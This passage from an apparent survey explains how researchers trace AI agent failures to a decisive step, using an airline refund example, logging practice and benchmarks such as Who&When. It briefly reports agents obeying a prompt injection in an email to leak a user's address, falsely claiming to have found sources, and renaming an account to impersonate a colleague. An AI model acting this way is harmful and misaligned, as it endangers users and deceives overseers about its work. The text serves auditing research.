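Part of this jump could come from mixing easy and hard runs. Suppose half of all runs have an error rate of 1 per cent per step and the other half have 30 per cent, and no step affects the next. In the pooled data, an error would still follow a correct step 13 per cent of the time and a wrong step 29 per cent of the time. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the same concern about methods that predict failures from runs on many different tasks. The running-total experiment avoids this problem because Sinha and colleagues changed the history while keeping the model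 and the task the same. Its results support the idea that earlier errors make later errors more likely, although the task was far simpler than processing a refund.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) claims that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. One Qwen model completed 75.8 per cent of short tasks. With independent errors it would have completed 33 per cent of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2 per cent. However, the average for all ten models in the study fell more slowly than independent errors would predict. They completed 76.3 per cent of the short tasks and 50.5 per cent of the long ones, compared with a prediction of about 34 per cent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, treats the independence assumption as a useful baseline that nobody has confirmed as a law. It describes runs as either going well or derailing badly,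 with no reliable way yet to predict which will happen.

An agent's ability to recover from a mistake seems to depend heavily on feedback from its environment. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76 per cent of cases but still solved the task 72 per cent of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 per cent of tasks, because they had less feedback to confirm a fix. The refund system in the airline example pays whatever amount the agent enters, so no feedback prompts the agent to return to step 6.

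The first wrong step in a record may also be harmless, because the agent may have recovered from it later. In about 43 per cent of the failed runs in the same study, the failure built up gradually, with no turning point.

The long delay in the airline example is realistic. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs, 88 of them from the collection with the content-filter crashes. In those 88, the fault typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67 per cent of the run's length. In a 40-step run, that would mean a fault near step 7 and a visible failure about 27 steps later. Misread tool results tended to take longer to cause a visible failure than wrong decisions or invented facts did, but this comparison includes only ten misreadings. Anthropic's Claude did the labelling, and no human checked how consistent its labels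 were.

### Why step explanations do not add up

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, ask how an investigator could combine a heatmap of what an agent saw, the attention weights from its reasoning and a log of its tool calls. The three have no common unit, so the investigator can't add them up or compare their sizes to decide which part was at fault. The paper also describes an error that enters at one step and causes a failure seven steps later. Explaining either step alone would not show how the two are connected.

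A common unit would not solve the problem either. Suppose the auditor measures everything by its effect on the probability of the £540 refund at step 38, and gets these made-up results:

| Change | Probability of the £540 refund |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.97 |
| Remove the note from step 6 | 0.95 |
| Remove the plan from step 20 | 0.94 |
| Remove both | 0.30 |
| Correct the note and let the agent redo the later steps | 0.04 |

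Removing the note alone changes little, as with the review that makes the same complaint twice, but here the first copy caused the second. Random ablations like AT2's would credit both copies but keep the rest of the text of steps 7 to 37 as it was, even though the agent would have written much of it differently with the correct rule in its notes. Measuring the full effect of 0.93 requires rerunning the agent from step 6, which a later section covers.

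Zhu and colleagues also object to dividing credit among an agent's parts with SHAP, a popular attribution method. SHAP compares how a system performs with each of the $2^n$ possible combinations of its $n$ parts. Most of these combinations make no sense for an agent, since it can't plan a refund without the part that reads the customer's request. This objection applies to components such as memory and planning, but it doesn't rule out scoring pieces of text, which an investigator can remove while the agent still runs.

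An explanation of the run must also include what the agent failed to do. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then waited 81 turns for a reply. On each of those turns, the agent waited because it believed it had asked Alex. That explanation is accurate for every turn, but it doesn't explain why the agent never checked whom it had written to.

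A useful explanation of the airline run might cover only four steps: the misread rule, the itinerary that should have corrected the mistake, the plan that repeated it and the payment. Explanations of the individual steps would help, but the auditor has to choose which steps matter and show how each affected the next.

### A comparison of attributions and run records

Chaduvula and colleagues tried to compare the two approaches in experiments. They first trained classifiers to separate advertisements for IT jobs from those for other jobs, then measured how consistently an attribution method ranked the words when the input changed slightly. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, and the logistic regression is an unusually easy model to explain, like the spam filter described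 earlier.

They then examined 50 runs by OpenAI's o4-mini on airline tasks from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents with simulated customers and a written policy. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. GPT-5, acting as the judge, read each record without being told the outcome and flagged six kinds of fault. One kind, faulty state tracking, covers errors like the one in the airline example, where the agent's picture of the case no longer matches the facts.

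| Fault | Flagged in failed runs | Flagged in successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State tracking | 53% | 19% |
| Following the user's intent | 63% | 42% |
| Keeping to the plan | 21% | 13% |
| Choice of tool | 26% | 29% |
| Noticing and recovering from errors | 68% | 68% |
| Correct use of tools | 32% | 45% |

Runs with a state-tracking flag succeeded 38 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for runs without one. This correlation doesn't show that losing track caused the failures. A difficult booking could make an agent lose track and also make it fail for some other reason, and the 50 runs don't include the repeated attempts at the same task needed to distinguish these explanations.

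The counts also disagree, because the percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, with state-tracking flags in 10 of the failures and 6 of the successes, but the paper's summary of the runs gives 22 failures and 28 successes. With the first set of counts, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). That is modest evidence, given that this is the most striking of six comparisons. If the three runs that are classified differently were failures without a flag, the rates would become 45 and 21 per cent, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time. If they were failures with a flag, the gap would widen.

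A second test, AssistantBench, had only 2 successes in 33 runs, or 6 per cent, although the paper reports an accuracy of 17.39 per cent beside these counts. The judge flagged a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, and Chaduvula and colleagues call this fault decisive. But if the flags were unrelated to success, there would still be about a 29 per cent chance that neither success was flagged.

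The success labels for the airline tasks are also doubtful. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38 per cent on them, because in some tasks the right outcome is to leave the database unchanged. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors and ambiguities in the tasks themselves. Results also vary with the software around the model. The o4-mini agent here succeeded in 56 per cent of runs, but the same model scored 18 to 22 per cent with different agent software in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The rate of state-tracking faults may therefore reflect the whole system as much as the model.

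The comparison with attribution is even weaker, because Chaduvula and colleagues did not apply an attribution method to the agent's decisions. They trained another logistic regression to predict success from the six flags, then used SHAP to find which flags most affected its predictions. SHAP could only rank kinds of fault, because the regression did not take the steps of a run as input. They also did not check the judge's flags against a known location for each fault. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether attribution on the agent itself could find a misread fare rule. It does show that a model judge reading the record can identify a specific suspected fault for someone to check.

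### What a run leaves behind

A run also gives the auditor evidence that a single prediction lacks. If the airline had asked a model in one call how much to refund, the auditor might have only the prompt and the answer "£540". The record of the 40-step run contains the fare rule that the lookup returned, the agent's note about the rule, and the itinerary. An auditor can find the mistake by comparing the rule with the note, without attention weights, gradients or access to the model. Huo and colleagues point out that such records are available for any agent, including one built on a closed model.

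Records can also reveal harm that an overall score does not show. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount. A benchmark scores these failed runs the same as failed runs that did no damage.

The evidence an auditor needs is often in the record before the run fails. Wang and colleagues found evidence that contradicted the error in 68 of their 95 failed runs. In 41 of those, an agent had received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. The study relied on a model's labels and included only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain ignored warnings, and a contradiction is easier to spot once the reader knows something went wrong.

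Records can also be incomplete. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's instructions may come from the benchmark, the surrounding software and the model provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct what the agent was given. Even a complete record may not show why the agent ignored the flown flight at step 14. The model may not have used that line of the itinerary, or it may have used it and wrongly concluded that the rule still allowed a refund. In the first case, the airline could make flown flights more prominent in the booking system, but in the second it would need to clarify the fare rule.

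## Recording a run and finding the step where it failed

An auditor can trace the airline's wrong refund back to step 6 only if someone saved what the fare lookup returned. According to Huo and colleagues, the record of each step contains the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action taken, and the observation that came back. Keeping the proposed action separate from the action taken is useful because the surrounding software can change or block a request.

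### What a record should contain

An agent that has a memory or works with other agents needs a fuller record. The right-hand column of this table uses variations of the airline run to give examples of faults that an auditor could miss.

| What to record | Fault that stays hidden without it |
| --- | --- |
| The full prompt of every model call, including text that the software added or cut | The software had dropped the fare rule from the context by step 38, so the agent could no longer check it |
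| Model version and settings, such as how much randomness the model uses when picking tokens | The provider updated the model, and the new version misreads the rule |
| Arguments, raw results and error messages of every tool call | The lookup returned last year's rule, which the agent read correctly |
| Every change to the agent's memory | The word "refundable" came from a note about another customer |
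| Messages between agents, with sender and recipient | One agent introduced a false claim, and the agent under suspicion only repeated it |
| Start and end times of every call | The booking changed between the lookup and the payment |

The record of a run needs to include raw results, not just the agent's summaries of them. If the record of step 6 contains only the agent's note, nobody can see that the note left out a condition of the rule.

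Agent frameworks log in different formats, so it is hard to build tools that read them all. Huo and colleagues point to OpenTelemetry, a monitoring standard that now has conventions for logging language models and agents. But even a complete record may not let an auditor reproduce the run, because the model picks tokens partly at random. Current testing frameworks offer little support for controlling or replaying those choices.

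Logging is also a legal duty for some systems. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most of these systems, the Act specifies the purposes the logs must serve but not the fields they must contain. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an airline's refund agent would probably fall outside these rules. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

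### Defining the decisive step

Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent and which step caused a run to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* set out the task and the definition of the decisive step that much of the later work uses:

$$t^*=\min\{\,t:\ s_t\text{ is an error, and correcting }s_t\text{ makes the run succeed}\,\}$$

Correcting any one of steps 6, 14, 20 and 38 might have made the airline run succeed. Step 6 is the decisive step because it is the earliest. A decisive step must also be an error itself. If the agent had passed the case to a member of staff at step 2, the customer might have received the right amount, but that doesn't make step 2 a mistake.

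Sometimes no single correction is enough. Suppose the agent had also sent the money to the wrong account. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, allow for this by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right result:

$$S^*\in\arg\min_S |S|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\tau^{(S\leftarrow S')})=o^*$$

Here $\tau^{(S\leftarrow S')}$ is the run after corrected steps replace those in $S$ and the later steps adapt freely, $f$ gives the run's final output, and $o^*$ is the correct output. In the wrong-account case, the set would contain two steps. The benchmarks usually record only one, so a method that correctly named both would get no extra credit.

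Both definitions refer to a run that never took place. Most of the methods below estimate what would have happened in that run by reading the record, without rerunning the agent.

### Who&When and its three procedures

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* also introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Software assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, and those runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and are usually longer. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied 44 of these and found a median length of 33 steps and a maximum of 130.

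The benchmark compared three ways of using a model judge. In the all-at-once procedure, the judge reads the whole record and names the agent and step responsible for the failure. In the step-by-step procedure, the judge reads the record from the beginning, one step at a time, and stops at the first step it considers decisive. In binary search, the judge decides which half of the record contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

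Each procedure could fail differently on the airline run. A judge that reads everything at once may choose step 38 because the payment there is conspicuous. A step-by-step judge may stop too early. If it wrongly flags each correct step with probability 0.05, it has only a 77 per cent chance ($0.95^5$) of reaching step 6. Binary search starts by choosing between steps 1–20 and steps 21–40. If the judge chooses the second half because of the payment, the search can never return to step 6.

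The methods also differ in how many tokens they process. At 1,000 tokens a step, the all-at-once judge processes 40,000 tokens. Binary search processes about 80,000 if each call contains only the part still under suspicion. A step-by-step judge that rereads the record so far at every step and never finds an error processes 820,000.

In 2025, the best accuracy for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was 53.5 per cent, achieved with the all-at-once procedure. The best accuracy for identifying the exact step was 14.2 per cent, achieved with the step-by-step procedure. Identifying the agent is easier because a team has few members and each of them takes many steps.

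### Checking a run against constraints

AgentRx, the method that Barke and colleagues propose, checks each step against explicit constraints before a judge chooses the decisive one. A model writes some constraints once for the whole run, from the descriptions of the tools and from the company's policy if there is one. It writes others along the way, from the task and what has happened so far. Each constraint $C$ has a guard $G_C$, which determines whether the constraint applies at step $k$, and an assertion $\Phi_C$, which tests whether the step meets it:

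$$\text{result}_C(k)=\begin{cases}\text{skip} & \text{if } G_C=0\\ \Phi_C\in\{\text{satisfied},\text{violated}\} & \text{if } G_C=1\end{cases}$$

AgentRx uses ordinary code to check constraints on structured data, such as whether one number exceeds another, and a model to check constraints that depend on meaning. It logs every violation with its evidence, and the judge reads this log together with the run.

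On the airline run, the log might look like this:

| Step | Guard | Assertion | Evidence of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | The agent has just looked up a fare rule | The agent's note keeps every condition of the rule | The rule allows a full refund only before the first flight, but the note just reads "refundable" |
| 14 | The booking system has returned an itinerary | The agent's view of the case fits the itinerary | The first flight is marked as flown, but the agent still expects to refund the fare |
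| 38 | The agent is issuing a refund | The amount is no more than the rule allows | The refund is £540 and the limit is £60 |

The judge has to pick the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure, which here is step 6. It then assigns that step one of nine categories, in this case misinterpretation of a tool's output. This category accounted for between 20.5 and 34.1 per cent of the decisive steps in each of the four groups of runs that Barke and colleagues labelled.

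The result depends on how the model words the constraint for step 6. If the constraint only checked whether the rule allows refunds, the note would pass, because the rule allows them in some cases. The first violation in the log would come later, at step 14 or 38. The judge may overrule the log, but it would have to find the missing condition on its own. An auditor can at least see in the log which constraints the model wrote and what evidence it used.

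Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improved step accuracy by 75 per cent on average over earlier work. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 20 to 35 per cent would count as a 75 per cent improvement. Other researchers have since tested AgentRx against the same basic procedures, with more mixed results.

### Following an error through the run

Two other methods try to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on. FALAT first has a model describe how the task should be solved, without showing it the intermediate steps, so that the agent's mistaken reasoning does not influence the description. FALAT then summarises the run at several levels of detail and marks suspicious steps. Finally, it labels how each later suspicious step relates to each earlier one, for example by building on it, correcting it, or introducing a new error.

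In the airline run, the plan at step 20 builds on the note from step 6, so FALAT should trace the failure back to the note. It keeps up to three candidate steps and checks whether correcting each one would have produced the right result. It then compares the step it selects with those up to two steps away, because a judge tends to favour an answer it has already chosen.

At best, FALAT identified the exact step where the run failed in 46.0 per cent of the automatically generated runs and 29.1 per cent of the hand-crafted ones, but Rafi and colleagues used a different model for each result. With MiniMax 2.5, it scored 46.0 and 25.9 per cent, or about 40 per cent over all 184 runs. CHIEF, an earlier method that also traces causes through the run, scored 37.3 and 17.0 per cent with the same model.

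Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, represent the links between steps as a graph. Some links follow from how the agents work together, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A model finds the others by checking where a step uses earlier content. From this graph, their method, DeFA, builds a smaller graph of how suspected errors spread, and a judge uses it to choose the decisive step. DeFA divides long runs into segments and gives the model each segment in full, along with summaries of the rest.

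In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. A browsing agent retrieved one ranking at step 12, an assistant compared it with the other at step 16, and the agents answered five at step 19. The correct answer was six, because the assistant had left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table from step 12. DeFA linked the three steps and identified step 16 as the failure, as the human annotators had.

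Deng and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison so far. They tested eight methods on all 184 runs, using the same three models for each. These are the percentages with one of the models, GLM-5.2:

| Method | Responsible agent | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 3 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 46.7 | 68.5 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 41.3 | 60.9 |
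| Binary search | 54.9 | 31.5 | 44.6 | 60.9 |
| AgentRx | 59.8 | 38.6 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
| DeepDebug | 58.7 | 38.6 | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8 | 43.5 | 51.6 | 65.2 |
| CockpitHAT | 63.6 | 42.9 | 51.6 | 65.2 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 57.1 | 71.7 |

DeFA found the exact step in 97 of the 184 runs, 17 more than the next best method. It also came first with the other two models, scoring 48.9 and 50.0 per cent. Deng and colleagues were testing their own method and did not include FALAT, so an independent comparison could change the ranking.

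Better models also seem to have helped. Binary search scored between 31.5 and 37.5 per cent with the three models, more than twice the best result from 2025. AgentRx beat binary search by 7 points with GLM-5.2 but by only about 1 and 2 points with the other two, so its advantage over this simple procedure depends heavily on the model.

### Errors planted on purpose

Labelling real failures is slow, so researchers also build collections such as Who&When Pro by inserting errors into runs at known steps. Deng and colleagues tested the same methods on 300 of its text runs. The all-at-once procedure with GLM-5.2 found the exact step in 69.7 per cent of them, compared with 17.9 per cent of the natural failures in Who&When. DeFA found it in 80.3 per cent of the Who&When Pro runs.

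In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) got an even higher score with a much simpler tool, a linear classifier trained on words and word fragments to rank the entries in each record. A second classifier then diagnosed the kind of error from the top-ranked entry. On 6,257 runs from Who&When Pro, the ranking found the exact step 90.9 per cent of the time. On 218 natural failures from another collection, TraceElephant, it found the exact step 27.1 per cent of the time, even though Duan and colleagues trained it on labelled runs from that collection too. The two other trained methods they tested scored 18.8 and 11.0 per cent there.

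A classifier that looks only at wording found 90.9 per cent of the planted errors, so they were very likely worded in recognisable ways. Wording may not explain the whole difference, because TraceElephant's runs are also longer, with about 27 candidate steps each compared with 6 in Who&When Pro. Either way, an auditor should not expect a score on planted errors to hold for real failures.

Finding the step first improved the diagnosis. The predicted agent and step were the same in both tests, but agent, step and kind of error were all correct in 77.5 per cent of the Who&When Pro runs when the classifier read only the chosen entry, and in 69.3 per cent when it read the whole run. The later consequences of an error apparently obscured what kind of error it was. However, if the chosen step is wrong, the classifier diagnoses the wrong text, which is a serious risk when the ranking finds only 27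 per cent of natural errors.

### Attribution without labelled steps

An organisation often knows which of its runs failed but not at which step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAP, a method for this situation that uses attention weights. An open model reads the failed runs and turns each step into a vector. SOAP finds the main directions in which these vectors vary and selects a range of them. Since most steps in a failed run are ordinary, a step whose vector aligns poorly with the selected directions gets a high error score $S(s_t)$.

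The highest score often falls on a later step, where the consequences of the error are more obvious than the error itself. SOAP therefore passes some of the score back to earlier steps. It adds up the attention that the tokens of step $t$ give to the tokens of an earlier step $i$, and rescales the totals so that the weights $w_{i,t}$ of all the earlier steps it considers add up to 1. The final score is

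$$\text{final score of step } i=S(s_i)+\frac{\gamma}{W_i}\,\big(w_{i,i+1}\,S(s_{i+1})+\dots+w_{i,T}\,S(s_T)\big)$$

where $T$ is the last step, $W_i$ is the total weight that later steps give to step $i$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps count.

Suppose only three steps of the airline run matter, and their error scores are 0.6 for the note at step 6, 0.3 for the plan at step 20 and 0.7 for the payment at step 38. On error scores alone, SOAP would blame the payment. Let the plan give the note a weight of 0.5, with the rest going to steps left out here, and let the payment give 0.4 to the note and 0.6 to the plan. With $\gamma=1$, the note's final score is

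$$0.6+\frac{0.5\times0.3+0.4\times0.7}{0.5+0.4}\approx 1.08$$

The plan gets 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.00. The payment stays at 0.70 because no later step depends on it, so SOAP now attributes the failure to the note.

The model that reads the record may not be the one that acted, so these weights can only suggest which steps are connected. Dividing by $W_i$ keeps an early step from scoring high just because many later steps attend to it somewhat. This matters because attention sinks strongly bias the weights toward early text.

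Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on half of each Who&When subset. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, it found 47.6 per cent of the decisive steps in the generated runs and 34.5 per cent in the hand-crafted ones. ErrorProbe with the same model found 39.7 and 21.8 per cent. But the hand-crafted test half has only 29 runs, so 34.5 per cent is ten of them. On the Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant, SOAP scored 23.2 per cent, below ErrorProbe's 28.3 per cent with the larger GPT-4o.

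SOAP also uses some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled runs, a fifth of each subset, to choose the layers, the range of directions and $\gamma$. An organisation without labelled runs would have to borrow these settings from elsewhere, and they may not suit its agents.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, score steps by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour:

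$$A(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model's probability for token $a$ in context $s$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier model's probability, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. If training lowered a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.2, its score is negative, which suggests that the token makes success less likely. A step's score is the average over its tokens. Oh and colleagues prove that the formula measures how much better an action is than the model's average action if the trained model is optimal for its training objective. Real models only approximate this condition. On Who&When, they report that the method came close to the step accuracy of one trained for failure attribution. It requires both versions of a model, and developers rarely release intermediate versions.

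### Search agents and visible reasoning

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger benchmark of natural failures, SearchAuditBench, which contains 1,243 failed runs by agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. An average run has 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, about 49,100 of them from search results and web pages. An auditor has fewer firm ways to check a web search than a refund, because there is no test suite or fare table to compare the search with.

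Liang and colleagues used only open models whose reasoning is visible, because they considered the reasoning necessary for auditing a run in detail. Without it, an auditor might see that an agent dropped a correct candidate answer but not whether the agent had overlooked the evidence or misunderstood the question. The researchers left runs with hidden reasoning to future work, so their scores may be too optimistic for agents built on closed models that hide their reasoning. They also kept only runs in which an annotator could identify the error from the record, which excludes some of the hardest cases.

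Their own method, SearchAuditor, has one model examine the run as a whole, backwards from unmet requirements of the question, and forwards from the beginning. A judge then compares the three resulting reports with the original messages. With GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor found the exact step in 44.9 per cent of runs, against 39.0 per cent for binary search, 38.3 per cent for the all-at-once procedure and 36.9 per cent for AgentRx. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, AgentRx did better than both binary search and the all-at-once procedure. Even with GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor got both the approximate step and the kind of error right in only 38.1 per cent of runs.

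In SearchAuditBench, 45.9 per cent of the labelled decisive errors were in the last third of the run, whereas Wang and colleagues found early faults in their 95 runs. In a quarter of the failures, the agent had retrieved text containing the right answer but did not give that answer. An auditor of a search agent should therefore not assume that the fault lies near the beginning or in the search itself.

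Liang and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses were useful, without relying on labels. They took 213 failed runs by the Kimi-K2.6 model on another set of questions and resumed each one from the step that SearchAuditor had identified as the point of failure, with written advice on what to change. The agent then answered 17.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 9.4 per cent when it started afresh without advice and 5.6 per cent when it was given a generic instruction to reconsider at the same step. With advice from the all-at-once procedure, it answered only 4.2 per cent correctly. A bad diagnosis can therefore be worse than none, because the resumed agent keeps the text that misled it.

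### How reliable the labels are

All the accuracy figures above measure agreement with human labels, which take time to produce. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on an average run, or 62.5 hours for 170 runs. Three people independently labelled 30 of these runs, and the agreement between each pair, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.89. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

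$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0.89 is high, but Barke and colleagues present it as evidence that people apply their categories consistently, and two people can agree that an agent misread a tool's output while disagreeing about the step. In SearchAuditBench, only one person labelled each run, after a model had suggested where the error might be, so its labels have no comparable check.

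Annotators also have many failures to choose from. Barke and colleagues counted 295 in the 44 Magentic-One runs, or nearly seven per run. They define the decisive step as the first failure from which the agent does not recover, so their choice can differ from Who&When's. In one run, Who&When marked a failure by the browsing agent. The team of agents got past this by switching to an agent that reads files, then failed because of an invented file path, which Barke and colleagues marked instead. Both labels can be right, because the team did recover from the browsing failure but might never have needed the file if the browsing had worked.

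Some labels may be wrong under either definition, such as the 25 that name an agent as the cause of failure when a content filter had crashed the run. A method that correctly identified the filter as the cause would be scored as wrong on those runs.

The meaning of "one step" varies. In one system that Barke and colleagues studied, a run typically had three steps, each containing about eight smaller ones. Finding the exact step that failed is much easier at the coarser level, but it tells a developer less.

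Researchers often allow for this ambiguity by accepting any answer within a few steps of the label. A window of one step on either side raised the accuracy of the all-at-once procedure with GLM-5.2 from 17.9 to 46.7 per cent. The judge may often have found the right place but miscounted or chosen the neighbouring message. With a window of three steps, the procedure scored 68.5 per cent, against DeFA's 71.7. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the same window, it scored 72.8 per cent, overtaking DeFA's 69.0.

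Such windows are very generous on short runs. In a ten-step run, the answer "step 5" is within three steps of seven of the ten possible labels, and about two thirds of the Who&When runs have ten steps or fewer. On the longer hand-crafted runs, FALAT was within five steps of the label in only 43 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In SearchAuditBench, annotators instead mark the range of steps they would accept for each run. Accepting any step in that range raised SearchAuditor's best score from 44.9 to 58.7 per cent. This allowance is fairer because the range depends on how ambiguous each failure is.

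When correcting any one of several steps could have prevented a failure, an auditor can report more than one. In the airline case, the error began at step 6, and step 38 was the last chance to avoid paying the wrong amount. The airline could address the first by making the condition in the fare rule more prominent, and the second by having the booking system check the amount before it pays.

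## Tracing one action back to what caused it

An auditor may have to explain an action even when the run succeeded. Suppose a customer asks where a delayed parcel is, and the agent refunds the order without answering. The customer is pleased and the log shows no error, but the company will want to know why the agent issued the refund. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to introduce agentic attribution, the search for what led an agent to take a particular action. In the paper's example, the agent had a stored memory of earlier refunds that earned high ratings.

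Sometimes the law also requires an explanation. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the EU AI Act's right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, although the logging duties that could support one have been postponed.

### Scoring components, then sentences

Qian and colleagues divide a run into components. Each component is one observation or one action, such as the user's request, a retrieved memory, a thought or a tool result. They take the action $a$ that they want to explain and show the model the run up to the first component, then up to the second, and so on. Each time, they compute the probability that the model would now take action $a$. A component's score is the increase it brings:

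$$g_i=\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_i)-\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

The model writes nothing new. It only assigns a probability to an action already in the record, so the auditor needs a model that returns such probabilities. For the £540 refund at step 38 of the airline run, the results might look like this, if the steps left out change nothing:

| Run shown up to | Probability of the £540 refund | Score of the last component |
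| --- | --- | --- |
| Fare rule | 0.02 | |
| Agent's note, step 6 | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| Itinerary, step 14 | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Plan, step 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The next stage examines the sentences within the highest-scoring components. For each sentence $s$, Qian and colleagues add two numbers. One is the fall in the log-probability of $a$ when they remove $s$ from the run so far. The other is the log-probability of $a$ when the model sees only $s$, minus its log-probability given the whole run so far. The term for the whole run cancels out, which leaves

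$$\text{score}(s)=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_i\text{ without }s)$$

A sentence therefore scores high if it makes the action likely by itself and the rest of the text does not.

Both stages test the model in situations an agent would never face. At step 6, the airline agent would normally check the booking before paying anyone, so an immediate refund is improbable whatever the note contains. The component scores therefore partly reflect whether it was the right moment for the action. When the model is given a single sentence, it has no task and no tools. The order of the components also affects their scores, because the plan gets credit only for what it adds to the note.

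Qian and colleagues say that other methods could score the sentences, including AT2, which uses calibrated attention weights. They did not test an attention-based method.

### What eight runs can show

They tried their method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They designed seven of the runs themselves and took the other from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. The agent behaved properly in four runs and did something undesirable in the other four.

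In one run, a user asked the agent to read an email about a project. The email contained an instruction to send the user's Amazon address details to a stranger, and the agent obeyed. The method gave its highest scores to the email and, within it, to that instruction. In another run, the agent failed to find a report online, claimed to have found "alternative sources" and wrote a training manual anyway. The method traced the manual mainly to the user's own request, which had described the report's findings. An auditor would then have good reason to doubt that the agent had found other sources.

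Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and Qian and colleagues kept those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was one of these in 93.75 per cent of cases, compared with 81.25 per cent for removing one sentence at a time. These percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so they apparently stand for 15 and 13 hits out of 16 components. That would be a difference of only two components, and 15 hits out of 16 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70 to nearly 100 per cent.

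The percentages also cover only the sentence stage, because the test looked for marked sentences within components the method had already selected. A wrong choice of component would not have lowered the score. The eight runs show that the method can find a cause when one passage plainly drives the action, as the instruction in the email did, but not how often it would succeed on ordinary runs, where several steps may repeat the same mistake. No one removed the email's instruction and reran the agent to see whether it would still send the address.

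### A benchmark with 1,351 runs

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger collection from three existing sets of agent tests. It contains 409 actions that served the user's task, 532 unsafe actions and 410 refusals to do something unsafe. Each run's label identifies the behaviour to explain and exactly one earlier component as its root cause. Some unsafe actions also have labels for the steps that passed on an attack or carried it out.

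Language models drafted these labels and checked their meaning, while ordinary code checked that causes came before effects. Chen and colleagues list human review among their contributions, but the procedure they describe has no human step.

They compared incremental attribution (the component stage described above) with leave-one-out, which removes one component from the full history and measures how much the log-probability of the behaviour falls. Neither method uses attention weights, so the benchmark does not yet show whether attention could find the labelled causes.

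Each method ranks all the components that came before the behaviour. Hit@1 is the percentage of runs in which the labelled cause comes first. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also gives partial credit, for example 0.5 for second place and 0.25 for fourth.

| Behaviour | Runs scored | Incremental, Hit@1 | Incremental, MRR | Leave-one-out, Hit@1 | Leave-one-out, MRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
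| Action that served the task | 409 | 62.1 | 0.80 | 37.2 | 0.65 |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1 | 0.56 | 54.1 | 0.70 |
| Refusal | 409 | 15.4 | 0.51 | 69.7 | 0.79 |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9 | 0.62 | 53.7 | 0.71 |

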